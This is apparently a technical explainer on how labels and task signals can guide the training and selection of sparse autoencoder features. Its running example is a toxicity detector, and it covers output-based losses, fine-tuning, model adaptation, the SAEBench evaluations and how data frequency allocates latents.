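# Using labels and task signals to train and select sparse autoencoder features

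## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the places where labels can enter

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for reading what a neural network represents while it processes an input. They are used in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks reach their outputs. Both work on the network's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, an activation has 768 numbers. Image models compute activations for small patches of a picture instead of tokens.

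A single number in a network's activations seldom matches anything a person would name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for recovering these directions by what they aim to find. A probe tests for a property named in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates thousands of directions at once from unlabelled data. Since 2024, several groups have built methods between the two.

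Suppose a team wants to build a toxicity detector and has several thousand online comments, each marked by human readers as toxic or not. The team runs every comment through a language model and stores the activations at one middle layer.

### Directions learned from labels

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's representations. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation $x$:

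$$p(\text{toxic}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $w$ is the probe's direction and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower the binary cross-entropy, $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is largest for confident wrong predictions. Here $y$ is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a clean one.

Readers label whole comments, but each activation belongs to a single token. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, gives each token the label of the text it comes from. To get one score per comment, the team can then average the token scores, as the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does, or take the highest. Averaging dilutes the effect of one slur in a long comment, while one odd token can determine the score if the team takes the highest.

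The difference in means is simpler still. The team averages the activations of the toxic comments, averages those of the clean ones, and subtracts:

$$v=\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}x\;-\;\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}x$$

Here $X^+$ and $X^-$ are the activations with the concept present and absent, and the dot product $x\cdot v$ serves as the detection score. This method requires no training, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that $v$ depends only on the two class averages, whereas logistic regression (the usual way of fitting a linear probe) fits its direction to the individual training examples and can separate the classes better when the direction between their averages separates them poorly. If the toxic comments in the sample are also more informal, $v$ will contain some informality. A probe can discount that part if informality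 varies widely within both groups, but it cannot distinguish the property the readers meant to label from another that is perfectly correlated with it.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns by copying. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the baseline version as

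$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $b$ terms are learned offsets and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent. It owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which decides when it fires, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. An encoder row therefore has the same form as a probe's weight vector. The difference lies in the training, since no one has told the SAE what the row should detect.

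The dictionary of decoder directions is much larger than the activation. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, start with 46,080 latents for the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small. With that much room an autoencoder could copy its input without finding any structure in it, so training has to limit how many latents fire together. The older way is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values, to the reconstruction error:

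$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The penalty also pushes all latent values towards zero, because it depends on their size as well as their number. TopK avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest values, setting the rest to zero and training on the reconstruction error alone. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Many experiments rely on Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

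Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the intuition behind sparsity is that a corpus may touch on a vast number of concepts, but a single sentence contains very few. If so, requiring a dictionary to describe each activation with a handful of directions puts some pressure on each direction to represent one concept. Training does not name the latents, so researchers or language models read the texts that activate each latent most strongly and write a description.

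### Sparsity, fidelity and steering

Comparisons of SAEs often use L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In a TopK autoencoder L0 is the chosen $k$, while under an L1 penalty it depends on training. A lower L0 makes each activation easier to describe but harder to reconstruct, so comparing reconstruction quality means little unless the dictionaries have similar L0.

Cross-entropy increase measures how much the reconstruction errors worsen the model's next-token predictions. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Researchers measure it with the original $x$, then with $\hat{x}$ in its place at the chosen layer and the later layers recomputed, and subtract the first value from the second. The increase can be large even when $\hat{x}$ is numerically close to $x$, if the later layers depend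 on the small part that is missing. KL divergence is a related measure that compares the model's full next-token probability distributions before and after the swap, whereas cross-entropy uses only the probability of the actual next token.

Raw values of the increase are hard to judge, so some papers convert them to a percentage, where 0% is the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that an autoencoder can score high and still make the model much worse. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

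Steering turns a direction from something to read into something to write. The simplest form adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha v$$

The steering direction can be a probe's $w$, a difference in means or an SAE latent's decoder direction, and the engineer has to tune $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ with a toxicity direction is meant to make replies less toxic. An SAE also permits clamping, which fixes latent $i$ at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. This shifts the reconstruction by $(c-z_i)\,d_i$, which varies from token to token. Wu and colleagues use a latent's encoder row for detection and its decoder direction for steering, whereas a probe uses one vector for both, although it was trained only for detection.

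### What a probe leaves out and what an SAE may lose

A probe finds only what somebody labelled. The team's detector will learn toxicity as the readers who labelled the comments understood it. If the comments also contain a coordinated harassment campaign in polite language, the probe will not reveal it. Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to detection and steering, known before the work begins, and as the output of discovery. They argue that SAEs are most useful for discovery. For a known concept, a probe trained on a few hundred labels takes little effort to build, and any more elaborate method has to beat it.

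An SAE can find concepts that no one thought to label, but it isn't guaranteed to find any particular concept. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same layer, with the same data and architecture, learned different latents. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that the concept a user wants is often missing from the dictionary. Even a concept that is present may not have its own latent.

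A concept may be split across several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those with a capital "L". Such a split does little harm, since anyone who notices it can use both latents. A toxicity concept split across insults, threats and several kinds of slur would be harder to reassemble. A split also need not reflect finer structure in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two clusters, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

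Absorption is harder to notice. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires there instead and includes the "begins with S" direction in its own. The sparsity penalty explains why, and Shi and colleagues' argument also applies to toxicity. Let $t$ be a direction for toxicity and $s$ a perpendicular one for slurs, both of length 1, and suppose slurs occur only in toxic comments. A toxic comment without a slur gives the activation $t$, and one with a slur gives $t+s$. The natural dictionary has a latent for each direction. On $t+s$ both fire with value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the toxicity latent's encoder row is changed to $t-s$ and the slur latent's decoder direction to $s+t$, then on $t+s$ the toxicity latent computes $1-1=0$ and stays off, while the slur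 latent alone reconstructs $t+s$ exactly. Nothing changes on $t$. Reconstruction is therefore still perfect for both kinds of comment, but the penalty on comments with slurs has fallen from 2 to 1.

The construction shows how the standard loss can favour a "toxicity" latent that misses every comment containing a slur. A team that checked only the comments on which the latent fires would not find these misses. The construction covers one simple family of dictionaries and does not prove that the lowest possible loss always involves absorption.

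The opposite error, which researchers call hedging, occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than concepts to represent. Using one latent for two concepts that tend to occur together then reduces the reconstruction error. If most of the angry comments in the training data were about politics, toxicity and politics might share a latent, and steering against one would also suppress the other.

### Four places for outside signal

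A plain SAE learns from its training activations and the loss on its reconstruction of them. Researchers can add further information by changing either one, by adding a loss on particular latents, or by choosing among the results after training.

| Where the signal enters | What it changes | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the model's output | Which errors in the reconstruction count | None, if the target is the model's own output |
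| Training data | Which activations the SAE learns from | None on single examples, though somebody picks the data |
| Label loss on chosen latents | What those latents fire on | Required |
| Selection after training | Which latents people use; the dictionary stays as it was | Required |

Braun and colleagues train end-to-end SAEs with a loss on the model's output, so the SAE no longer has to copy the activation. Instead, its reconstructions have to preserve the model's next-token distribution. The frozen model supplies the target, so the team would not need its toxicity labels. The SAE would represent toxicity to the extent that the model's predictions depend on it, for instance because hostile replies tend to follow hostile comments. If the model represents two kinds of insult differently but predicts the same text after both, this loss does not reward the SAE for distinguishing them.

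A task signal measures success at some job, and it does not always require labels. Reproducing what the model already does requires none, but giving the right answer requires somebody to know that answer. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a signal of the second kind. It trains a small extra network to predict the correct answer to a question from certain latents, and a separate loss ties each of those latents to a named concept. The first loss needs labels for the answers, and the second needs labels for the concepts. In the toxicity example, matching the model's own predictions needs no labels, but training latents to predict the readers' verdicts does.

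The team can change the training data without changing the loss. It would train its SAE on activations from online comments, or continue training a general SAE on them, instead of using a broad sample of text. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and one trained on a narrower corpus uses more of them for the distinctions found there. Peng and colleagues list latents from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, including one for the debt ceiling and one for postal reform. An SAE trained on comments might learn latents for sarcasm or for particular kinds of abuse, but none would necessarily match the readers' idea of toxicity. This method doesn't require labels, but a team that adds extra toxic comments so that the SAE sees enough of them is using its labels to choose which comments to add.

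A label loss acts on the latents directly. The team sets aside one latent for toxicity, called a reserved latent, and adds a loss term that grows when the latent's value does not match the readers' label. The remaining free latents still learn without labels. In *SCAR*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) built a conditioned autoencoder for toxicity and attached it to a language model without changing the model's weights. The encoder row of a reserved latent learns much as a probe does. Unlike a probe, the latent also has a decoder direction, which the reconstruction loss shapes together with all the others, so the team can use the same latent as a detector and as a candidate for steering. The free latents may still carry the same information about toxicity as before.

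People don't have to label each example themselves. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the texts that express each concept. Someone still had to supply the concepts, which matching the model's output does not require.

Labels can also be used after the SAE has been trained. The team runs its labelled comments through an existing SAE and looks for the latent that best separates toxic comments from clean ones. Gao and colleagues fit a tiny probe to each latent and keep the latent whose probe has the lowest error. Wu and colleagues rank latents by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If one latent is not enough, a k-sparse probe picks the $k$ most useful latents and fits a linear classifier to those alone, which can help when the SAE has split a concept across several latents.

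Selection takes little compute, because the team can download a public SAE instead of training one. But it is limited to the latents that SAE already has, and a search always returns a best latent, even when none of them is good. A latent that detects toxicity well may still be a poor one to steer with, so latents for steering can be chosen on other evidence. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which steers GPT-2 and Gemma away from toxic text, selects latents by their maximum activations in one set of experiments. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a supervised pipeline to select and relabel latents, because they think *AxBench* underrated SAEs.

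## Training the autoencoder on the model's output instead of its activations

A plain SAE trains on squared error, which counts each part of an activation by how much it varies, whether or not the later layers use it. Take a token whose activation has two independent parts, each with an average of zero. One part, $p$, records how far into the text the token stands, and its variance is 9. The other part, $h$, records how hostile the text is, and its variance is 1. The later layers ignore $p$ and choose an angry reply over a friendly one with probability $\sigma(h)$. The dictionary has room for one direction. (Its one latent may go negative here, to keep the arithmetic short.)

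The average squared error is 1 if the SAE stores $p$ and loses $h$, and 9 if it stores $h$ and loses $p$. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to $p$ leaves an error of $1+8\sin^2\theta$, so mixing the two is no better than storing $p$ alone. Training on squared error therefore keeps $p$ and loses $h$, so the model, running on the reconstruction, gives every comment a 50% chance of an angry reply.

Training on the output instead favors storing $h$ over $p$. At $h=1$, the original model replies angrily with probability 0.73. Leaving out $h$ lowers this probability to 0.5, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 0.12. If the autoencoder stores $h$ and leaves out $p$, the prediction stays the same for every token, so the divergence is zero.

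Braun and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. Just before layer 10, one direction has more variance than any other, largely because of extreme values at the first token of each text. When they replaced its value at all later tokens with values from unrelated text, the model's predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. A plain SAE nonetheless had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, while an SAE trained on the output had two latents in the same region.

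### Three losses

Training on the output uses the same swap that measures cross-entropy increase. The original model gives the activation $x_k$ at each layer $k$ and the next-token distribution $y$. With the reconstruction $\hat{x}_l$ inserted at the SAE's layer $l$, the later layers produce new activations $\hat{x}_{l+1}, \hat{x}_{l+2}, \dots$ and a new distribution $\hat{y}$. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

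$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=\lVert x_l-\hat{x}_l\rVert_2^2+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL+later}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y)+\phi\lVert z\rVert_1+\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{x}_k-x_k\rVert_2^2$$

All three losses include the same sparsity penalty on the latents $z$, weighted by $\phi$. $L$ is the number of layers, and $\beta$ sets the weight on the later layers. The local loss is the standard SAE loss. The other two drop the squared error at layer $l$. Their gradients pass back through the frozen later layers but update only the SAE.

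A plain SAE can train on stored activations, which a team computes once, shuffles and reuses for many SAEs. A loss on the output requires running the model's later layers at every training step. Weighting the squared error by the model's gradients approximates that loss with less compute.

### Fewer latents for the same predictions

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs of each kind at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and picked three that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

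| Layer 6 of GPT-2 small | Local | KL only | KL plus later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Cross-entropy increase | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Training time on one GPU | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The model's cross-entropy without an SAE is 3.139, so an increase of 0.145 is under 5%. To keep the increase that small, the plain SAE needs two and a half times as many active latents per token as the KL-only SAE. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. Across the three layers, training on the output took about 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the plain SAE. Neither enlarging the plain SAE's dictionary by two-thirds nor doubling its training data noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy.

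Some of the plain SAE's extra latents made distinctions that matter little for the model's predictions. It had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by", "Posted by" and "Directed by". The corresponding latents in the SAE with the later-layer term fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Which is better depends on the use, and the plain SAE would be more useful for finding directors' names, for example.

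The KL loss also minimises nearly the same quantity as cross-entropy increase, so a better score on that measure is expected. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this concern but argue that the dictionary's purpose is to explain the model's performance. They also checked whether the latents had become harder to describe. A language model wrote descriptions of about 200 latents per SAE, and a second model used them to predict where the latents fire. At similar L0, latents from the plain SAE and the SAE with the later-layer term scored about equally. At similar cross-entropy increase, the later-layer SAE scored higher in layers 2 and 6. These checks do not test whether latents match concepts named beforehand.

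### What matching the output leaves open

In the small case above, an SAE trained on KL alone has to store $h$, but the loss does not determine its decoder direction. Suppose the latent takes the value $h$ and has decoder direction $(c,1)$, where the first entry is the part along $p$. The reconstruction is then $(ch,\,h)$. Since $p$ does not affect the later layers' output, the KL divergence is zero for every value of $c$, and two training runs can end with different values. The latent fires correctly in both runs, but steering with it could have unintended effects. Adding a multiple of $(c,1)$ changes $p$ by $c$ times as much as $h$, and $p$ may affect the output at values that don't normally occur.

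GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a reconstruction with the right direction and the wrong length can have nearly the right effect. Training on KL alone therefore constrains length only loosely. At layer 6, the KL-only SAE's reconstructions after the first token were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the plain SAE. But each layer adds its result to the activation it received, and those results do not shrink to match. The mixture that reaches the next layer therefore differs from the original, even when the final prediction is the same.

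Braun and colleagues measured these changes and found that the KL-only SAE had much larger squared errors than the plain SAE at every later layer, although the two did equal damage to the predictions. They also retrained each kind of SAE with a different random seed and looked for each decoder direction's closest match in the other run. The plain SAEs learned similar directions both times, though other researchers have found plain SAEs less stable than this. The KL-only SAEs learned quite different directions, but their L0 and cross-entropy barely changed, so those two metrics alone would not reveal the difference.

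The later-layer term removes much of this freedom. In the small case, $p$ stays in the activations even though no later layer uses it, because layers add to an activation without erasing it. The later-layer error in $p$ is the average of $(p-ch)^2$, which equals $9+c^2$ and is smallest when $c=0$, so there is now one best decoder direction. In GPT-2, the SAE with this term had later-layer errors close to the plain SAE's in the last layers, and its directions were similar across seeds.

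The term again rewards the SAE for keeping parts of the activation that the output does not need, so if $\beta$ is too large in the small case, the SAE goes back to storing $p$. At layer 6, the later-layer SAE used 36.8 latents per token, compared with 27.5 for the KL-only SAE, though it had fewer live latents overall and did slightly less damage. Braun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 in layer 10, and note that they did not search widely for the best weights.

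### Adding the output loss at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, argues that most of the benefit does not require training on the output from the start. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, with stored and shuffled activations. For the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

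The squared error here is measured at the SAE's own layer, and both of Braun and colleagues' output losses omit it. It constrains the decoder directions without any comparison at later layers, and it preserves the SAE's original reason for storing $p$. Karvonen also fine-tuned an SAE on KL alone. That SAE had almost the same effect on the model's predictions, but its squared error was much worse.

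Squared error and KL divergence differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer, so a fixed weight that suits one SAE would be badly wrong for another. Recomputing the factor $\alpha$ for every batch solves this by making the two terms equal in size. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so a 1% reduction in either term lowers the loss by the same amount.

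This short stage cut the cross-entropy increase by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen compared it with training on KL and squared error together for all 500 million tokens. The short stage did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active latents and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not fully converged. The short stage saves more compute when a team trains several SAEs on the same layer. By Karvonen's estimate, collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer takes up to 48 times as much compute with the output loss, because the model has to run past that layer, then run a backward pass, and do both separately for each SAE.

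One experiment suggests that so little training is enough because much of the error is simple. Karvonen froze the SAE's weights and trained a rank-2 adapter on them, a correction in which every latent's change is a combination of the same two vectors. This recovered more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning, even though such a correction cannot give each of tens of thousands of latents its own new meaning. A small extra layer after the SAE recovered about 60% of the gain, but adding it to an already fine-tuned SAE brought almost no further improvement, so the different methods seem to correct the same error.

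Publicly released SAE suites have begun to include this step. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and report fine-tuning "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's loss. Their evaluation does not compare those SAEs with the versions before fine-tuning, so it adds no evidence on whether the gains hold in larger models. Karvonen used Gemma 2 2B and a model with 160 million parameters, and Braun and colleagues used GPT-2 small and a model with one million parameters.

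### What SAEBench measures

Better predictions with the SAE inserted do not guarantee useful latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests to measure usefulness more directly.

| Test | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Insert the reconstruction and measure the model's cross-entropy, on a scale where zeroing the activation scores 0 |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
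| Sparse probing | Pick the $k$ latents that differ most between examples with and without a concept, and fit a probe to them |
| Absorption | For concepts such as "begins with S", measure how often the main latent stays off while other latents carry the concept |
| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and see whether the model moves Paris to Japan but still has Parisians speaking French |
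| Unlearning | Push latents tied to biology texts to negative values, and check that the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on data where profession and gender go together, switch off the latents for gender, and see whether it gets better at profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the latents for one class and compare the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others |

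Sparse probing with $k=1$ is the test closest to choosing one latent from a public SAE as a toxicity detector. SCR and TPP are more demanding because they set latents to zero, which removes a concept completely only if the team has found every latent that carries it.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs and concluded that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably improve the other scores. Their clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on reconstruction but best on five of the eight tests. Training on the model's output mainly improves the cross-entropy side of that trade-off, so its effect on the other tests needs to be measured.

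Some of the tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's current measures. One check used artificial activations built from known directions, so a perfect dictionary could be written down. SCR scored that dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the TPP test switched off 50 or more latents, scores fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either test.

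The audit also measured how much an SAE's score changes when the same test is rerun with a different random seed. For sparse probing with one latent, two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, requires a difference of only 0.004 and was the most reliable measure in the audit. Karvonen's study and the model-adaptation study described below both used the older version.

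### Mixed results on usefulness

Karvonen's fine-tuning substantially improved ReLU SAEs, the older design with an L1 penalty, on sparse probing and RAVEL, but made them worse on SCR. It had smaller and less consistent effects on TopK SAEs, which improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.

If SCR and TPP are excluded in light of Chanin's audit, both reported gains for the TopK SAEs disappear and their two declines remain, while the ReLU SAEs keep their gains and their main decline disappears. On the remaining tests, fine-tuning on the output helped the older ReLU design but did little or nothing for the newer TopK design. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more to gain because their reconstructions start out worse and because the L1 penalty makes their latent values too small. Both explanations are consistent with the idea that a short fine-tuning run corrects a simple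 fault.

SAEs trained on KL and squared error from the start did notably worse than the alternatives on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP, despite similar cross-entropy. Even excluding SCR and TPP, they did worse on two tests. Karvonen thinks the order of the data may partly explain this. A loss on the output needs whole passages, so the tokens in a batch are related, whereas ordinary SAE training mixes tokens from many texts. But the SAE trained on squared error alone in this comparison also used unshuffled data, so related tokens could explain the gap only if they harm training with KL more than training on squared error alone.

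The other explanation is a limitation of the tests. Most of them score an SAE on categories people name, but an SAE that follows the model's predictions may learn latents that are closer to what the model computes and further from those categories. Karvonen raises this possibility, but no experiment in the paper settles it. Either way, the practical result is the same for the toxicity team, because the readers' idea of toxicity is a category people named. These runs also do not test Braun and colleagues' losses, which have no squared error at the SAE's own layer.

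### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE fixed and change the model around it. They use low-rank adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning a large model cheaply. Each weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training learns a small correction made of two thin matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$Wx\;\rightarrow\;Wx+ABx$$

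The target is again the original model's output, so the adapted model with the SAE inserted is trained to match the next-token distribution of the original model without it. On Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of training closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap, and the method worked better on larger models, up to Gemma 2 27B. This is the best evidence here that an output loss can reduce the gap in a model of that size, although the reduction comes from changing the model.

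Using adapters was also faster. On Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 after a total of 12 hours training the SAE and the adapters, compared with 243 hours for an SAE trained on KL from the start. On Llama 3.2 1B, the KL-trained SAE eventually reached a lower cross-entropy than the adapted model, but it took more than 156 hours and may still not have converged.

The repair again looks simple, because an adapter on only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of what adapters on all the later layers achieved. Predictions improved on average but became worse on 37% of tokens. In Karvonen's direct comparison of the two methods, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

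Adapters can change when a latent fires, and so what it detects, only if some of them are in layers before the SAE. With Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, because adapters in earlier layers could change how many latents fire. The SAE and the layers before it stay the same, so every latent fires exactly as before on a given text. A toxicity latent that missed sarcastic insults will still miss them, and only its effect on the output can change. A TopK SAE fixes the number of latents that fire, so the team could adapt all the layers and change the SAE's input.

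They ran that all-layer version on SAEBench. The score for sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. This 0.028 gain is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin requires, although that threshold comes from a different SAE and is only a rough guide. SCR and TPP improved more, while automated interpretability and absorption each got very slightly worse. These scores give little reason to think that adapting the model produced better detectors.

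Chen and colleagues also tested steering, with latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. They measured how much steering raised the likelihood of texts on the topic, on a scale where the original likelihoods run from 0 to 100. The adapted model gained 2.5 points more than the original for the Trump latent and less than one point more for each of the others. The two models differed little on unrelated texts, apart from a small improvement for machine learning. These results are encouraging, but the effect is small. The test measured the likelihood of finished texts and did not examine what the model writes when steered.

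The case for this method is strongest when researchers insert several SAEs at once, for instance to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another, because the errors compound. With seven SAEs inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78. However, adaptation also changes the model being studied. Chen and colleagues found that the adapted model's activations were slightly closer to the original's than when the SAE was inserted without adapters, but they accept that some uses require the unmodified model.

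### Replacing the model's output with a label

Every method so far asks the SAE to preserve what the model already predicts. A team with labels could ask for the right answer instead. In the toxicity example, the model would read a comment with the reconstruction inserted and state a verdict, and the loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log \hat{y}(\text{the readers' label})$$

together with a sparsity penalty. The change looks minor, since the gradients take the same route through the frozen model, but it alters what the SAE is for. Suppose the model mistakes a sarcastic insult for praise. Under the KL loss, the best reconstruction leads to the same mistake. Under the label loss, the SAE does better if it adds some hostility that was not in the activation, so that the later layers reach the right verdict. The result might be a useful toxicity filter. As an account of the original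 model it would be wrong, and wrong in exactly the cases where the model fails.

A label also provides far less information than the KL loss, which compares probabilities for every possible next token at every position in the text. A toxicity label gives only one yes or no per comment. An SAE trained only on these labels could fit them with two latents, one for yes and one for no, and learn nothing else. Learning a varied dictionary therefore requires keeping another loss that rewards variety.

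Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, avoid both problems in a method called ClassifSAE. They start with a language model that has already learned to classify sentences, and take as labels the verdicts that this model gives, including its mistakes. A small classifier learns to predict those verdicts from a chosen group of latents $z_{\text{class}}$, while the SAE as a whole still has to reconstruct the activation. The loss adds three parts:

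$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(z_{\text{class}}),\hat{v}\big)+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}$$

Here $g$ is the small classifier, $\hat{v}$ is the model's verdict and CE is cross-entropy. The last term penalises a latent that fires on more than about a tenth of the sentences. Human labels are used only earlier, to train the language model. Training is quick because the gradients don't pass through the model's later layers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it took 14 minutes, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for a rival method that runs those layers. The drawback is that $g$ may use the latents differently from the model's own layers.

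Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE and a plain TopK SAE on the same sentences and compared them on seven language models and four tasks, including spotting offensive tweets. To measure influence, they switched off one latent at a time on the sentences where it was active, ran the model's actual later layers, and counted how often the predicted label changed. Averaged over the tasks, switching off a ClassifSAE latent changed the label more often in six of the seven models. In the smaller Pythia model the rate rose from 2% to 14%, but in the two largest models the rates were close, at 11.3% against 11.6% for Mistral and 17.6% against 16.0% for Llama.

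In all seven models, the sentences that activated a given latent were also more alike in meaning with ClassifSAE. The labels explain only part of these gains. Separate tests of the two additions showed that the classifier increased the latents' influence on the verdict, while the limit on how often a latent fires made its sentences more alike. A plain SAE could use that limit without any labels.

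## Training or fine-tuning the autoencoder on data from the task

ClassifSAE adds terms to the loss, but a team can also keep the standard reconstruction loss and train on activations from different text. Training allocates latents to the concepts that most reduce the average error, so a concept is more likely to get a latent if it is common in the training text. Choosing text for this purpose is a weak form of supervision, since it doesn't label which tokens contain the concept.

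### How frequency decides which concepts get latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe this competition with a simple model. Concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, where it adds a direction of length 1 to the activation. If the SAE has no latent for the concept, it loses that direction and has an error of 1 each time the concept occurs. If it has one, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. With $n_i$ latents for concept $i$, the average loss is

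$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i p_i L(n_i),\qquad L(0)=1,\quad L(n)=\lambda\ \text{ for } n\ge 1$$

A latent for concept $i$ lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best use of $N$ latents is one for each of the $N$ most frequent concepts.

Suppose the toxicity team wants a latent for veiled threats, which occur in 1 of every 100,000 tokens of general web text. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the $i$-th most common concept occurs in one of every $i$ tokens. The team then adds comments in which one token in ten belongs to a veiled threat, until these comments make up a tenth of the training text.

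| | General text | With the added comments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens containing a veiled threat | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss saved by a latent for veiled threats | 0.000009 | 0.009 |
| Loss saved by the least useful latent in the dictionary | 0.000055 | about 0.00005 |
| Do veiled threats get a latent? | No | Yes |

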